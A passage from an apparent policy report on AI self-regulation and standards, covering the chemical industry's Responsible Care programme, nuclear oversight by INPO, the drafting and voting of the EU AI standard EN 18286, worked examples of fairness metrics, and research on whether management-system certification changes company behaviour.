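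Signing mainly changes how a company proves that it obeys the law. A signatory can point to the code, which the Commission expects to reduce paperwork and increase legal certainty. A company that hasn't signed must show some other way that it meets the same duties, as xAI must for transparency and copyright. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

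Meta therefore gained less by refusing to sign the European code than it would have by staying out of an American voluntary code. Anthropic could drop its promise to pause by publishing a new policy, but a company that drops the European code still has the duties the code was meant to help it meet.

It is too early to know whether this makes signatories behave better. The Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to the 24th of that month. For the code's first year, companies that ignored it faced the threat of later enforcement but no immediate fine. Older industries have much longer records of whether companies keep voluntary promises.

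### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In US surveys, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for the mistakes of others.

The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Its roughly 180 members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce their waste but didn't specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could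 expel a member but had never done so for breaking the codes.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the business scholars King and Lenox tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. Most of these companies did not belong to the association, so King and Lenox had a comparison group of non-members, which Wang and colleagues lacked.

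They first weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, using the amounts that required an emergency response under American law if accidentally released. This was one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for relatively harmless ones such as isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant would normally emit given its size and type of product. A plant that emitted more than this counted as dirty for its type, even if a larger plant emitted more in total.

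Members were larger and better known than other companies, and they polluted more than others of their type. King and Lenox had expected this, because a well-known company has more to lose from the industry's bad reputation, and a heavy polluter can use membership to look respectable.

King and Lenox found no sign that the programme made its members clean up faster. In the simplest comparison, members improved more slowly than other companies after it began. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, partly because few companies joined or left during the period, so the test had few changes in membership to use. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than others, which would make them look worse than they were.

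The chemical industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. King and Lenox found that companies outside the programme improved at least as fast as its members, so the members' share of that fall did not prove that the programme's code worked. Crediting a voluntary AI code with an improvement requires a similar comparison with companies that did not sign it.

In a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They used statistical methods designed to separate the effect of membership from differences between companies that chose to join and those that didn't. They concluded that membership had, if anything, made pollution worse.

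The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, has since changed the programme. Outside auditors now check nearly 1,200 facilities, according to the council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024). The council reports that its members have cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45% since 2017, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2%. It attributes the rise to more facilities reporting. These figures do not compare members with other companies, so they cannot show what the auditors achieved.

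### Why nuclear operators listened to their peers

American nuclear plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident. Like Responsible Care, it was a private response to a disaster, but its inspectors visited every plant, and its members had strong reasons to act on what the inspectors found.

After the 2010 spill, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered INPO as a model for the oil industry and described its inspections. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people, some borrowed from other utilities, studied the site's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks there. INPO graded the site from 1, the best, to 5, which meant problems serious enough to shut it down.

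Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and revealed every site's grade. An executive whose site received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. The others had a selfish reason to listen carefully, because they all shared the industry's reputation.

The utilities' joint insurer could also see the grades, and it charged more to cover poorly rated plants. It required plants to belong to INPO or prove they had equivalent oversight, and in practice a utility that left INPO would have risked losing its insurance.

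The strongest threat came from the government. From 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. INPO was not satisfied with the owner's response and kept pressing, and its concerns prompted the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to order a shutdown. A panel convened by INPO then called the owner's plan to restart the plant seriously flawed, and several top executives lost their jobs.

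| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO around 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 180 chemical companies | 26 utilities |
| Who checked | Each company assessed itself | INPO's staff and people from other utilities |
| Who saw the results | The trade association | All the chief executives, the insurer and, in serious cases, the regulator |
| Pressure on poor performers | Advice and offers of help | Peer pressure, higher premiums and the threat of a shutdown |

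Emergency reactor shutdowns became much rarer, and the rate of radiation accidents fell to about a sixth of its 1980s level. It is hard to know how much of this improvement INPO caused, because every utility joined, leaving no outsiders for comparison, and the NRC was inspecting the same plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and questioned whether a body paid by the industry can be impartial. The public can't easily judge, because INPO keeps its grades secret.

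Safety also partly paid for itself. INPO's head of strategy told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so a utility that follows good advice can save money. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, called INPO's inspections "way more intrusive" than his agency's.

New companies have less reason to submit to oversight bodies. Camacho found that only one of the nine start-ups in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Most start-ups exploring new reactors have never built one, so they have no shutdowns to avoid and have not yet seen any benefit from INPO's advice. A consultant who used to work for the NRC said that newcomers tend to see it as more red tape. Some may join later, when they need insurance.

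The leading AI companies are also few and share a reputation, but they differ from nuclear utilities in ways that would weaken an AI version of INPO. Regulation limited competition between utilities, so a utility that closed a reactor for repairs did not have to fear permanently losing its customers to a rival. AI companies compete to launch first. They also do not depend on a single insurer that can raise their premiums or cancel their cover, and the United States has no AI regulator like the NRC.

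### When promises hold

Companies are most likely to keep a promise when doing so is easy or benefits them. All 16 White House signatories described what their models could do, and utilities saved money by preventing shutdowns. Anthropic kept to its policy while the safeguards were manageable, but gave up its promise to pause when it expected them to become too difficult. However, eight companies failed to publish a document they had promised in Seoul, even though doing so would have been easy.

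Companies seem to need two further things to keep expensive promises. Someone outside the company must be able to tell whether it has kept its promise, which requires precise wording and access. Someone must also impose consequences if the company breaks it, as other executives, an insurer and a regulator did at INPO. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs "informed outsiders" with power to impose sanctions. In a later article for the Tuck School of Business, King added that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation.

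Clear wording and penalties each work poorly alone. Stricter penalties would not have made a promise to "empower" a safety team enforceable, because people could not have agreed on whether a company had broken it. The Seoul promise to publish a framework was clear but carried no penalty, and two-fifths of the companies did not keep it.

This evidence comes from a few cases that differ in many ways, so it cannot show how much each condition contributes. It does count against the most optimistic prediction of self-regulation's supporters, that companies will usually keep their word to protect their reputations. Chemical companies had a terrible reputation to repair and a detailed code for doing so, yet joining the programme did not make them clean up any faster. INPO's case fits the views of binding law's supporters better, although the regulator did not act alone. INPO's own inspectors found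 the problems at Peach Bottom, and they could press the owner so hard because the NRC could close the plant.

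## How technical standards for AI are written

Technical standards are one source of the precise wording that outsiders need to judge whether a company has kept a promise. A company can promise to follow a published document that lists the tests to run and the records to keep. In the EU, the presumption of conformity gives the people who write harmonised standards even more influence, because they decide much of what the AI Act requires in practice. Nobody elects these people, and the public cannot easily find out who employs them.

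### Four organisations that write AI standards

The largest collection of AI standards comes from SC 42, a joint committee of two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, counted 44 published SC 42 standards and 48 in preparation in July 2026. The published ones include a common vocabulary for AI, methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI in an organisation. A companion standard from 2025 sets requirements for the firms that certify that companies meet ISO/IEC 42001.

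The European committee, JTC 21, had published 18 documents by the same date and was working on 35. CEN and CENELEC set it up in June 2021. Its main job is to write the standards the European Commission requested for high-risk AI systems, but one of its 2026 standards covers the competence of professional AI ethicists.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework offers voluntary guidance under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. In July 2024 NIST added a supplement on generative AI that covers 12 risks, including false answers and help with making weapons.

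IEEE, an international association of engineers, writes standards on narrower subjects. IEEE 7000 (2021) describes how to deal with ethical concerns while designing a system, IEEE 7001 (2021) covers the transparency of autonomous systems, and IEEE 7003 (2024) covers bias in algorithms.

Companies anywhere can choose to follow any of these documents. But an international standard creates the presumption of conformity under the AI Act only if the European bodies adopt it and the Commission accepts it.

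### Drafting the standard on quality management

In May 2023, before the AI Act became law, the European Commission requested standards on ten subjects, including quality management, which EN 18286 covers. It revised the request in 2025.

Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, anyone writing a European standard must first check whether an international one would do. The obvious candidate, ISO/IEC 42001, was unsuitable partly because it defines risk differently from the AI Act, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives, whereas the AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

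If a company's hiring tool rejects qualified applicants, the company's own risk is that employers will sue it or stop buying the tool. It could reduce that risk with contracts that make employers responsible for mistakes, but those contracts would do nothing for the applicants. ISO/IEC 42001 does call for companies to assess how their systems affect people, but the Commission wanted a standard built around the Act's definition of risk.

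A working group of JTC 21 wrote the draft. Its convenor, who runs the meetings, came from Small Business Standards, an EU-funded association that represents small companies. Experts appointed by national standards bodies discussed successive versions. Commission officials attended and explained the law but did not write any of the text. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI drafts then in progress. Their main concerns were the drafts' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and how the standards fitted together.

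The committee tries to reach unanimous agreement before it releases a draft. If it can't, the chair judges whether there is still consensus. If the consensus is in doubt, the national members can decide by majority. National bodies may not publish competing standards while the European work continues.

### Public comments and a vote by country

The draft, then called prEN 18286, went out for comment on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18286*. This stage, the public enquiry, normally lasts 12 weeks. People send comments to their national standards body, which also votes on the draft. The German body, DIN (2026), took comments on its German and English edition until 20 April 2026 and sold copies from €149.80, though national bodies often let people read drafts free online during the comment period.

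The committee then had to decide how to handle each comment and prepare a final text for the formal vote. National bodies have eight weeks to vote yes or no and cannot attach conditions. The vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*.

CEN and CENELEC have different voting rules. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), went to CEN's members, so CEN's rule applied. CEN has 34 members, each a national standards body with one vote. Under the rules in CEN-CENELEC (2026), a standard passes if it meets two conditions:

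- At least 55% of the votes are in favour.
- The countries in favour have at least 65% of the combined population of the countries that voted.

CEN doesn't count abstentions. When the Commission has requested the standard, CEN counts the votes once for all 34 members and again for only the 29 members from the European Economic Area (EEA), which are the EU's 27 countries plus Iceland and Norway. CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* traces this practice to a 2022 EU regulation. Britain, Türkiye, Switzerland, Serbia and North Macedonia can vote, but the EEA members' votes decide the result.

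Suppose that everyone votes and only Germany, France and the Netherlands, which together have 170 million people, oppose a standard.

| Count | Members in favour | Population in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 members | 31 (91%) | 458.3 of 628.3 million (72.9%) | Passes |
| The 29 EEA members | 26 (90%) | 286.1 of 456.2 million (62.7%) | Fails |

Since the results conflict, the technical committee has two weeks to discuss the problem before it goes to CEN's technical board. If the board cannot reach consensus, its EEA members decide by a weighted vote. Three countries could therefore block a standard that 31 support. But if the Netherlands abstained, CEN would exclude the Dutch population from the calculation. Support among EEA members would then rise to 65.3%, and the standard would pass.

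Companies cannot vote, but their employees can sit on the committees that decide how each country votes. One such committee, Luxembourg's AI committee, has 28 delegates. The rules require national bodies to take account of everyone affected by a standard, but the final vote is counted only by country and population, so a standard can pass without support from consumers or workers.

After the vote, CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286 in July. Every national body then had to adopt it unchanged, normally within six months, and withdraw any conflicting standard.

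The Commission still had to decide whether the text did what the AI Act requires. It often hires consultants to assess standards, but planned to use its own AI specialists for this one. The published decision gave the standard legal effect on 14 October 2026, nearly three and a half years after the first request. Digital Policy Alert identifies it as Implementing Decision 2026/2274.

The European Parliament or an EU government can object to a harmonised standard after the Commission cites it. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. If a standard is not good enough to cite, the Commission can write its own *common specifications* instead.

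### Who can afford to take part

Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, described JTC 21 in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* as having hundreds of experts from 35 countries working in several groups. Smith called it the largest and most inclusive committee anyone in the standards community had seen.

Experts join through their national standards body, which does not usually pay them. A large AI company can pay its engineers to attend meetings, and has good reason to, because a standard that resembles its existing procedures will cost it less to follow. Independent researchers and small charities have to find the time and money themselves.

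The EU covers some of these costs. Its StandICT programme has paid over €7 million to more than 900 European experts, or less than €8,000 each on average, for work on many kinds of digital standards. The EU also funds four associations to represent groups that standards committees might otherwise neglect. The Commission gave their average annual grants for all standards work, including work on AI:

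| Association | Whom it represents | Average annual EU grant |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small companies | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Trade unions | €366,000 |

If a full-time expert costs €150,000 a year, ETUC's grant would pay for two people to follow standards across all industries. The four associations can speak and comment on a European standard but cannot vote on it.

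They have still had some influence. Small Business Standards led the group that drafted EN 18286, and ETUC leads a task group on making JTC 21 more inclusive. ANEC has experts in all of the committee's working groups. ANEC and BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) called the European system "ill-equipped" to deal with AI's risks to consumers. Two years later, CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* credited ANEC's experts with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning and presented the standard as stronger protection for consumers.

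### Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates corporate lobbying, thinks large companies dominate JTC 21. In January 2025 it reported that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. JTC 21's inclusiveness group sent its own questionnaire that March. According to the Commission, the results showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee.

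The two results are closer than they look. CEO's 55% is about 79 people, which leaves 64 others. If eight of the 79 were consultants who called themselves independent, counting them with the others would give the others a majority of 72 to 71. A consultant may also be independent in the sense of having no employer, but still earn most of their income from AI companies. CEO therefore wants consultants to name their clients.

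Neither figure measures influence well. Someone who writes the first draft and attends every meeting has more effect on a standard than someone who comments once, but a headcount gives them equal weight. Minutes and drafts would show who proposed what, but under CEN and CENELEC rules, working documents should not leave the organisations involved. Their code of conduct also restricts participants from revealing who else attended a meeting or whom those people work for. Even the committee's internal website lists only the national body that appointed each expert.

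Corporate Europe Observatory complained about the European Commission to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make minutes and working documents public, and ensure a better balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September.

The dispute depended partly on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, although private organisations write them. In 2024 it ruled that the public interest justified giving people access to certain harmonised standards. CEO argued that the drafting process should be open too. The Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, and that releasing preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

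The Commission also rejected CEO's suggestion to copy the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Those rules would exclude people who work for AI companies and deprive the committee of their technical knowledge. This is a fair reason not to ban them but a weak reason not to name their employers, since an engineer from Microsoft could keep drafting while the public knew that Microsoft paid her.

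CEN and CENELEC answered that they had done more than usual to inform the public. JTC 21 has a website, anyone can comment on a draft through a national body, and ETUC edits a newsletter about the work, with about 500 subscribers at the time. These efforts help people follow the committee's progress, but by the time a draft reaches public enquiry, experts have already agreed on a structure and rejected alternatives that outsiders may never hear about.

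In April 2026 Anjinho wrote to the Commission's president that important questions about transparency remained. The letter, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest also justified releasing minutes, agendas and participant lists.

Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, closed the case on 25 November 2026. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. It concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and was working to involve more of civil society, and that the finished standards received a meaningful review. But Anjinho stressed the importance of transparency and suggested ways the Commission could encourage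 more of it. An Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, so CEO won some support for its argument but did not gain access to the papers.

### Turning fairness into a test

Standards work best when everyone agrees on what to measure. Cement of strength class 42.5, for example, must withstand a pressure of at least 42.5 megapascals in a standard test after 28 days. Any suitably equipped laboratory can crush a sample and get roughly the same result. The Commission wants something similar for AI. In its checklist for assessing standards, it asks for clauses that leave no room for arbitrary choices and tests that other people can repeat.

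The AI Act makes this difficult because it requires makers of high-risk systems to reduce risk until what remains is "judged to be acceptable", but gives no number. Suppose the hiring tool described earlier still rejects 30 of 300 qualified applicants after its repair. It would pass if the standard allowed an error rate of 10%. If the limit were 5%, the company would have to halve wrongful rejections to 15. Engineers can measure the error rate, but they can't work out from their measurements which limit to choose.

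Fairness is harder still, because reasonable definitions can conflict. Suppose the 1,000 applicants belong to two groups. Group A has 600 people, 200 of them qualified, and group B has 400, 100 of them qualified. The repaired tool passes 180 qualified people from group A, 90 from group B, and no unqualified people.

One possible test is whether qualified people have the same chance of passing in both groups. The tool meets this test, since it passes 90% of the qualified applicants in each. Another is the *four-fifths rule*, a guideline that American officials have used since the 1970s to look for discrimination in hiring. Under this rule, the lower pass rate should be at least 80% of the higher one. The tool fails because it passes 30% of all applicants in group A and 22.5% in group B, and 22.5 is only 75% of 30.

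Suppose the company then changes the tool so that it passes six more qualified people from group B. The group's pass rate rises to 24%, which is exactly 80% of group A's, so the tool satisfies the four-fifths rule. But a qualified person in group B then has a 96% chance of passing, compared with 90% in group A, so the tool fails the test of equal chances. Even a tool that passed every qualified applicant and nobody else would fail the four-fifths rule, because a larger share of group A is qualified.

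Someone who trusts the employer's measure of qualifications may prefer the test of equal chances, while someone who thinks group B has fewer "qualified" people because employers refused to give them experience may prefer the four-fifths rule. They disagree about what society owes the applicants, and critics of the European system object to a private committee settling such questions and calling it technical work.

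A committee can avoid setting a limit for errors by regulating the procedure. It might require each company to set its own limit, explain it and keep a record. An auditor could easily check for the record, and a careful company might benefit from having to think the question through. But the company would then make the political choice of how many wrongful rejections are acceptable, even though it gains from a lenient limit.

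The Commission answers that elected legislators set the AI Act's requirements and that officials check whether each standard meets them. These checks can catch a clause that plainly contradicts the law. They are less useful when the law requires only that something be "acceptable", because limits of 5% and 10% might both qualify. If the Commission wrote common specifications, it would at least be responsible for choosing the limit. However, it told the Ombudsman that it had no immediate plan to write any and would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered unsatisfactory standards.

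### The missed deadline and the shortcut

CEN and CENELEC planned to finish the AI standards by August 2025, a year before most duties for high-risk systems were due to begin, but missed the date. Smith blamed the number and complexity of the standards, the limited resources of the organisations writing them, and the need for agreement among so many people. The Commission had also requested standards on subjects that had no established practice.

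Such delays are common in other industries. Smith recalled that the revision of Europe's main cement standard had gone on for more than a decade, even though cement is far easier to test than fairness. Harmonised standards for the cybersecurity of radio equipment arrived only in 2025. Until then, nearly all manufacturers had to plan to pay an outside body for an assessment.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures, intended to make the main standards available by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments. The measures would also let a draft skip the formal vote if it won the vote held during its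 public enquiry.

Skipping the formal vote saves at least eight weeks, but it weakens the public enquiry. Normally, a committee may skip the vote only if it has accepted no changes to the technical content. Under the October measures, the committee would deal with comments in the next version of the standard. A charity could convince the committee that the draft contains a serious mistake, and the mistake could still go into a published standard that companies might use for years.

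The measures led to what Smith called "heated debates" among JTC 21's experts over working methods, participation rules and governance. He saw a conflict between finishing in time for the law and producing sound standards that most people could accept. CEN and CENELEC defended the small group as a temporary way to consolidate the drafts, and said they had consulted the associations for consumers, workers, small companies and the environment.

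EN 18286 entered its public enquiry two weeks after the boards' decision to allow the shortcut, but members still held a formal vote on it the following June.

### Sixteen more months for high-risk AI

The delay eventually changed the law. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that included postponing the high-risk duties. At JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen that week, the Commission urged the committee to deliver the "long-overdue" standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. ETUC, in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), did not expect the package to affect the committee's work significantly.

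The amendment, European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), became law in July 2026. It gives the late standards as one of its reasons, because they and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment systems had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

| Type of high-risk AI | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring or policing | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
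| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as machinery | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

A company selling a hiring tool thus had 16 more months to meet the Act's requirements on risk, data quality and human oversight. Laws on discrimination and data protection still applied, but job applicants had to wait longer for the Act's extra protection.

The recorded causes of the delay include a huge committee and subjects with no settled methods. These explain it without the deliberate stalling by industry that sceptics who fear regulatory capture might suspect. Late standards also cost companies money, since a company without one has to find another way to prove that it complies. Still, the delay shows a weakness in relying on private committees. If they miss a deadline, legislators must either enforce a law without the promised instructions or postpone it, as they did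 in 2026.

### What was ready in December 2026

In early December 2026, EN 18286 appears to have been the only standard that gave companies a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. The other main standards for high-risk AI were still drafts when Luxembourg's authorities listed them in July.

| Subject | Document | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | In legal effect since 14 October 2026 |
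| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Public enquiry opened on 7 May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft on sale in mid-2026 |
| Transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3 | Drafts in July 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft in July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Draft in July 2026 |
| Quality of datasets | prEN 18284 | Draft in July 2026 |
| Assessing whether a system complies | prEN 18285 | Draft in July 2026 |

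iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives the enquiry date for the cybersecurity standard. EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of its enquiry to legal effect. At that pace, the cybersecurity standard would take effect in late April 2027, leaving companies about seven months to apply it before the hiring and policing rules begin. Any draft whose enquiry starts after 18 December 2026 would take effect too late for those rules, unless the committee skipped the formal vote or the Commission worked faster.

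## Whether adopting a standard changes what a company does

Companies began adopting AI standards well before EN 18286 gave any of them a legal advantage. Their reasons matter because a company that wants a certificate to show customers may do only what the certifier checks, whereas one that fears a lawsuit over its product has to care how the product behaves.

### Why companies adopt standards

Companies often adopt a standard because a customer asks for it. A bank that buys a hiring tool can't easily inspect the software, so its purchasing department may demand a certificate, and a supplier without one may lose the contract. KPMG Canada (2026) gave a related reason for getting certified to ISO/IEC 42001, saying that boards and regulators increasingly ask whether companies can show that they have the right controls. The firm also advises other companies on AI and expects to share what it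 learned with clients who face the same questions.

Investors apply pressure too. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *AI governance at a crossroads* (2026) reports that a group of investors managing more than $11 trillion has questioned companies about how they govern AI.

Insurers can require companies to follow a standard or charge them more for ignoring it, as the American nuclear operators' insurer did. AI insurance of this kind is only beginning. One American start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has written its own standard for AI agents and links its insurance to audits against it.

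Courts refer to standards when they decide whether a company was careless. Following an industry's usual practice is evidence of reasonable care, but American judges do not treat it as conclusive. In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most other tug owners did not supply radios either. An AI company could follow its industry's standard and still lose a case if the judge thought the whole industry was too lax.

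Some laws reward adoption directly. The EU's presumption of conformity is the strongest example. Texas offers a narrower reward under an AI law that took effect in January 2026. A company can escape liability for a violation it discovers through an internal review if it substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. This gives companies a reason to look for faults as well as write procedures.

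### How many companies have adopted them

Nobody has a good count of the companies that have adopted AI standards. NIST does not certify companies that use its AI Risk Management Framework, so there is no register of users. ISO counts certificates for its main standards each year, but ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard it published in December 2023, is not among the 16 listed in GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025). The survey lists about 1.47 million certificates for ISO 9001, on quality management, and 676,000 for ISO 14001, on environmental management.

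The broadest evidence on AI comes from AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), a project of UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation. Its staff used a language model to search the public documents of 2,972 companies, most of them large, then checked a sample of the results and invited the companies to correct them. Only 13% of the companies publicly claimed to follow any named AI framework. (One page gives 28.7%, but the rest of the text fits the lower figure.)

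| Framework | Share of the companies that named one | Approximate number of companies | Share of all 2,972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 53% | 205 | 6.9% |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 12% | 46 | 1.6% |
| ISO/IEC standards on AI | 10% | 39 | 1.3% |

These figures are probably too low, since a company can follow a framework without announcing it. A BSI survey found that 26% of organisations were taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001. This may well overstate adoption, because BSI sells certification and "taking steps" could mean anything from a full audit to reading the document.

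The AI Company Data Initiative concludes that companies are much more likely to adhere to a framework when the law requires it, because far more of them cite the EU AI Act than any other framework. This evidence is weaker than it looks. Nearly half of the companies that cited the Act operate outside the EU, but it also covers foreign companies that sell AI there, so some of them were only acknowledging a law that binds them.

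In BSI's *The rise of AI accountability* (2026), 34% of large enterprises reported having a programme for governing AI, compared with 16% of small and medium-sized ones. The gap fits the sceptics' expectation that standards suit companies that can afford the paperwork, though large companies also tend to use more AI and so have more to govern.

### What two certifiers would find in the same hiring tool

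ISO 9001, ISO 14001, ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 are *management-system standards*. They set out how a company should organise its work, and a certifier checks that the company has the required processes and uses them. A *performance standard* instead sets a result the product must achieve, such as the pressure a block of cement must withstand.

Suppose the maker of the invented hiring tool, which wrongly rejects 90 of 300 qualified applicants, seeks two certificates, one for ISO/IEC 42001 and one for an imaginary performance standard that allows wrongful rejections of up to 10%.

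| | Management-system certifier | Performance certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for | The company's AI policy, risk assessments, test records and list of responsible staff | The tool and a set of applicants whose qualifications are known |
| Does | Interviews staff and compares a sample of records with the procedures | Runs the applicants through the tool and counts the mistakes |
| Original tool, 90 wrongful rejections | Can pass, if the company measured the errors and followed its own rules for accepting them | Fails, at 30% |
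| Repaired tool, 30 wrongful rejections | Can pass | Passes, at exactly 10% |

The first certifier could give the same certificate to both versions of the tool without being careless, because the certificate concerns the company. For example, in April 2026 the Danish software company Auditdata (2026) received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its use of AI in software development, consulting and internal work. The certificate states that it "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services".

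Management-system audits can also miss a change in how people use a tool. Eva Erpenbach, who studies how organisations oversee AI, gives examples in *Board Oversight of AI*. A company may approve a model for summarising documents and later use it to rank them, or staff may stop questioning a tool that was only supposed to advise them. The approval and the risk register entry stay the same, so an auditor who checks the records finds them in order. Erpenbach recommends that boards regularly check what a system now does and who relies on it.

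A performance test has different weaknesses, and the first is that a bad tool can pass by luck. Suppose the limit on wrongful rejections is 10%, the tool's true rate is 15%, and the certifier tests it on 40 qualified applicants. The tool passes if it rejects four or fewer, which will happen about 26% of the time. With 400 applicants and a limit of 40 rejections, the chance of passing falls below 1%. A performance standard therefore has to specify the size of the test as well as the limit.

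Companies can also design a product to pass a test. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The maker of a hiring tool could get a similar result without any trick by training the tool on applicants very like those in the test.

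The result also goes out of date when the company updates the model or sells it to an employer with different applicants. The management system has an advantage here because it requires the company to keep testing after certification. A buyer who wants a reliable tool would benefit from asking for both certificates.

### What ISO 14001 and ISO 9001 achieved

Researchers have had decades to study the two most popular management-system standards. One of them, ISO 14001, requires a company to identify its effects on the environment, set goals and check its progress, but does not limit how much the company may pollute.

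Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, two political scientists, tested whether ISO 14001 reduced pollution anyway. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), they compared certified and uncertified plants among more than 3,000 American plants that counted as major sources of air pollution under the Clean Air Act. They allowed for each plant's earlier emissions and compliance record, and used statistical methods to address the possibility that cleaner plants were more likely to seek certificates. The certified plants reduced their emissions more than the others. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), a companion paper on about 3,700 plants, found that certified plants also complied better with air pollution law.

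This is a better result than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme achieved in the 1990s. The most obvious difference is that outside auditors checked ISO 14001 companies, while Responsible Care members assessed themselves. Potoski and Prakash called even these audits a "weak sword" because companies did not have to publish the findings. The plants were also subject to government inspection, whether or not they were certified. The study therefore shows what a management standard can add to regulation, but provides little evidence of what one would do alone.

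For *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel studied ISO 9001, a standard that requires consistent procedures for meeting customers' requirements. They matched companies in California that adopted the standard with similar companies that didn't, for a sample of nearly 1,000. The adopters were much more likely to stay in business, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, jobs and average pay.

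The results for workers' safety, which ISO 9001 does not directly cover, were weaker. Adopters became slightly more likely to report no injuries, but Levine and Toffel found no fall in the total cost of injuries. A standard may mostly improve what its adopters want to improve. Matching cannot rule out that better managers both adopt standards and run companies that grow.

Averages like these hide companies that get certified without changing how they work. Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor surveyed ISO 9000-certified companies in China for *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards* (2006). Some had built the standard into their work, while others complied only symbolically and did not follow the procedures for which they had been certified. Both kinds had been certified, so customers could not have told them apart by their certificates alone. Companies complied more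 fully when their customers cared about the standard, monitored them and were likely to punish lapses.

Deepa Aravind and Christmann found in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011) that plants that implemented ISO 14001 thoroughly had better environmental performance than certified plants that did not.

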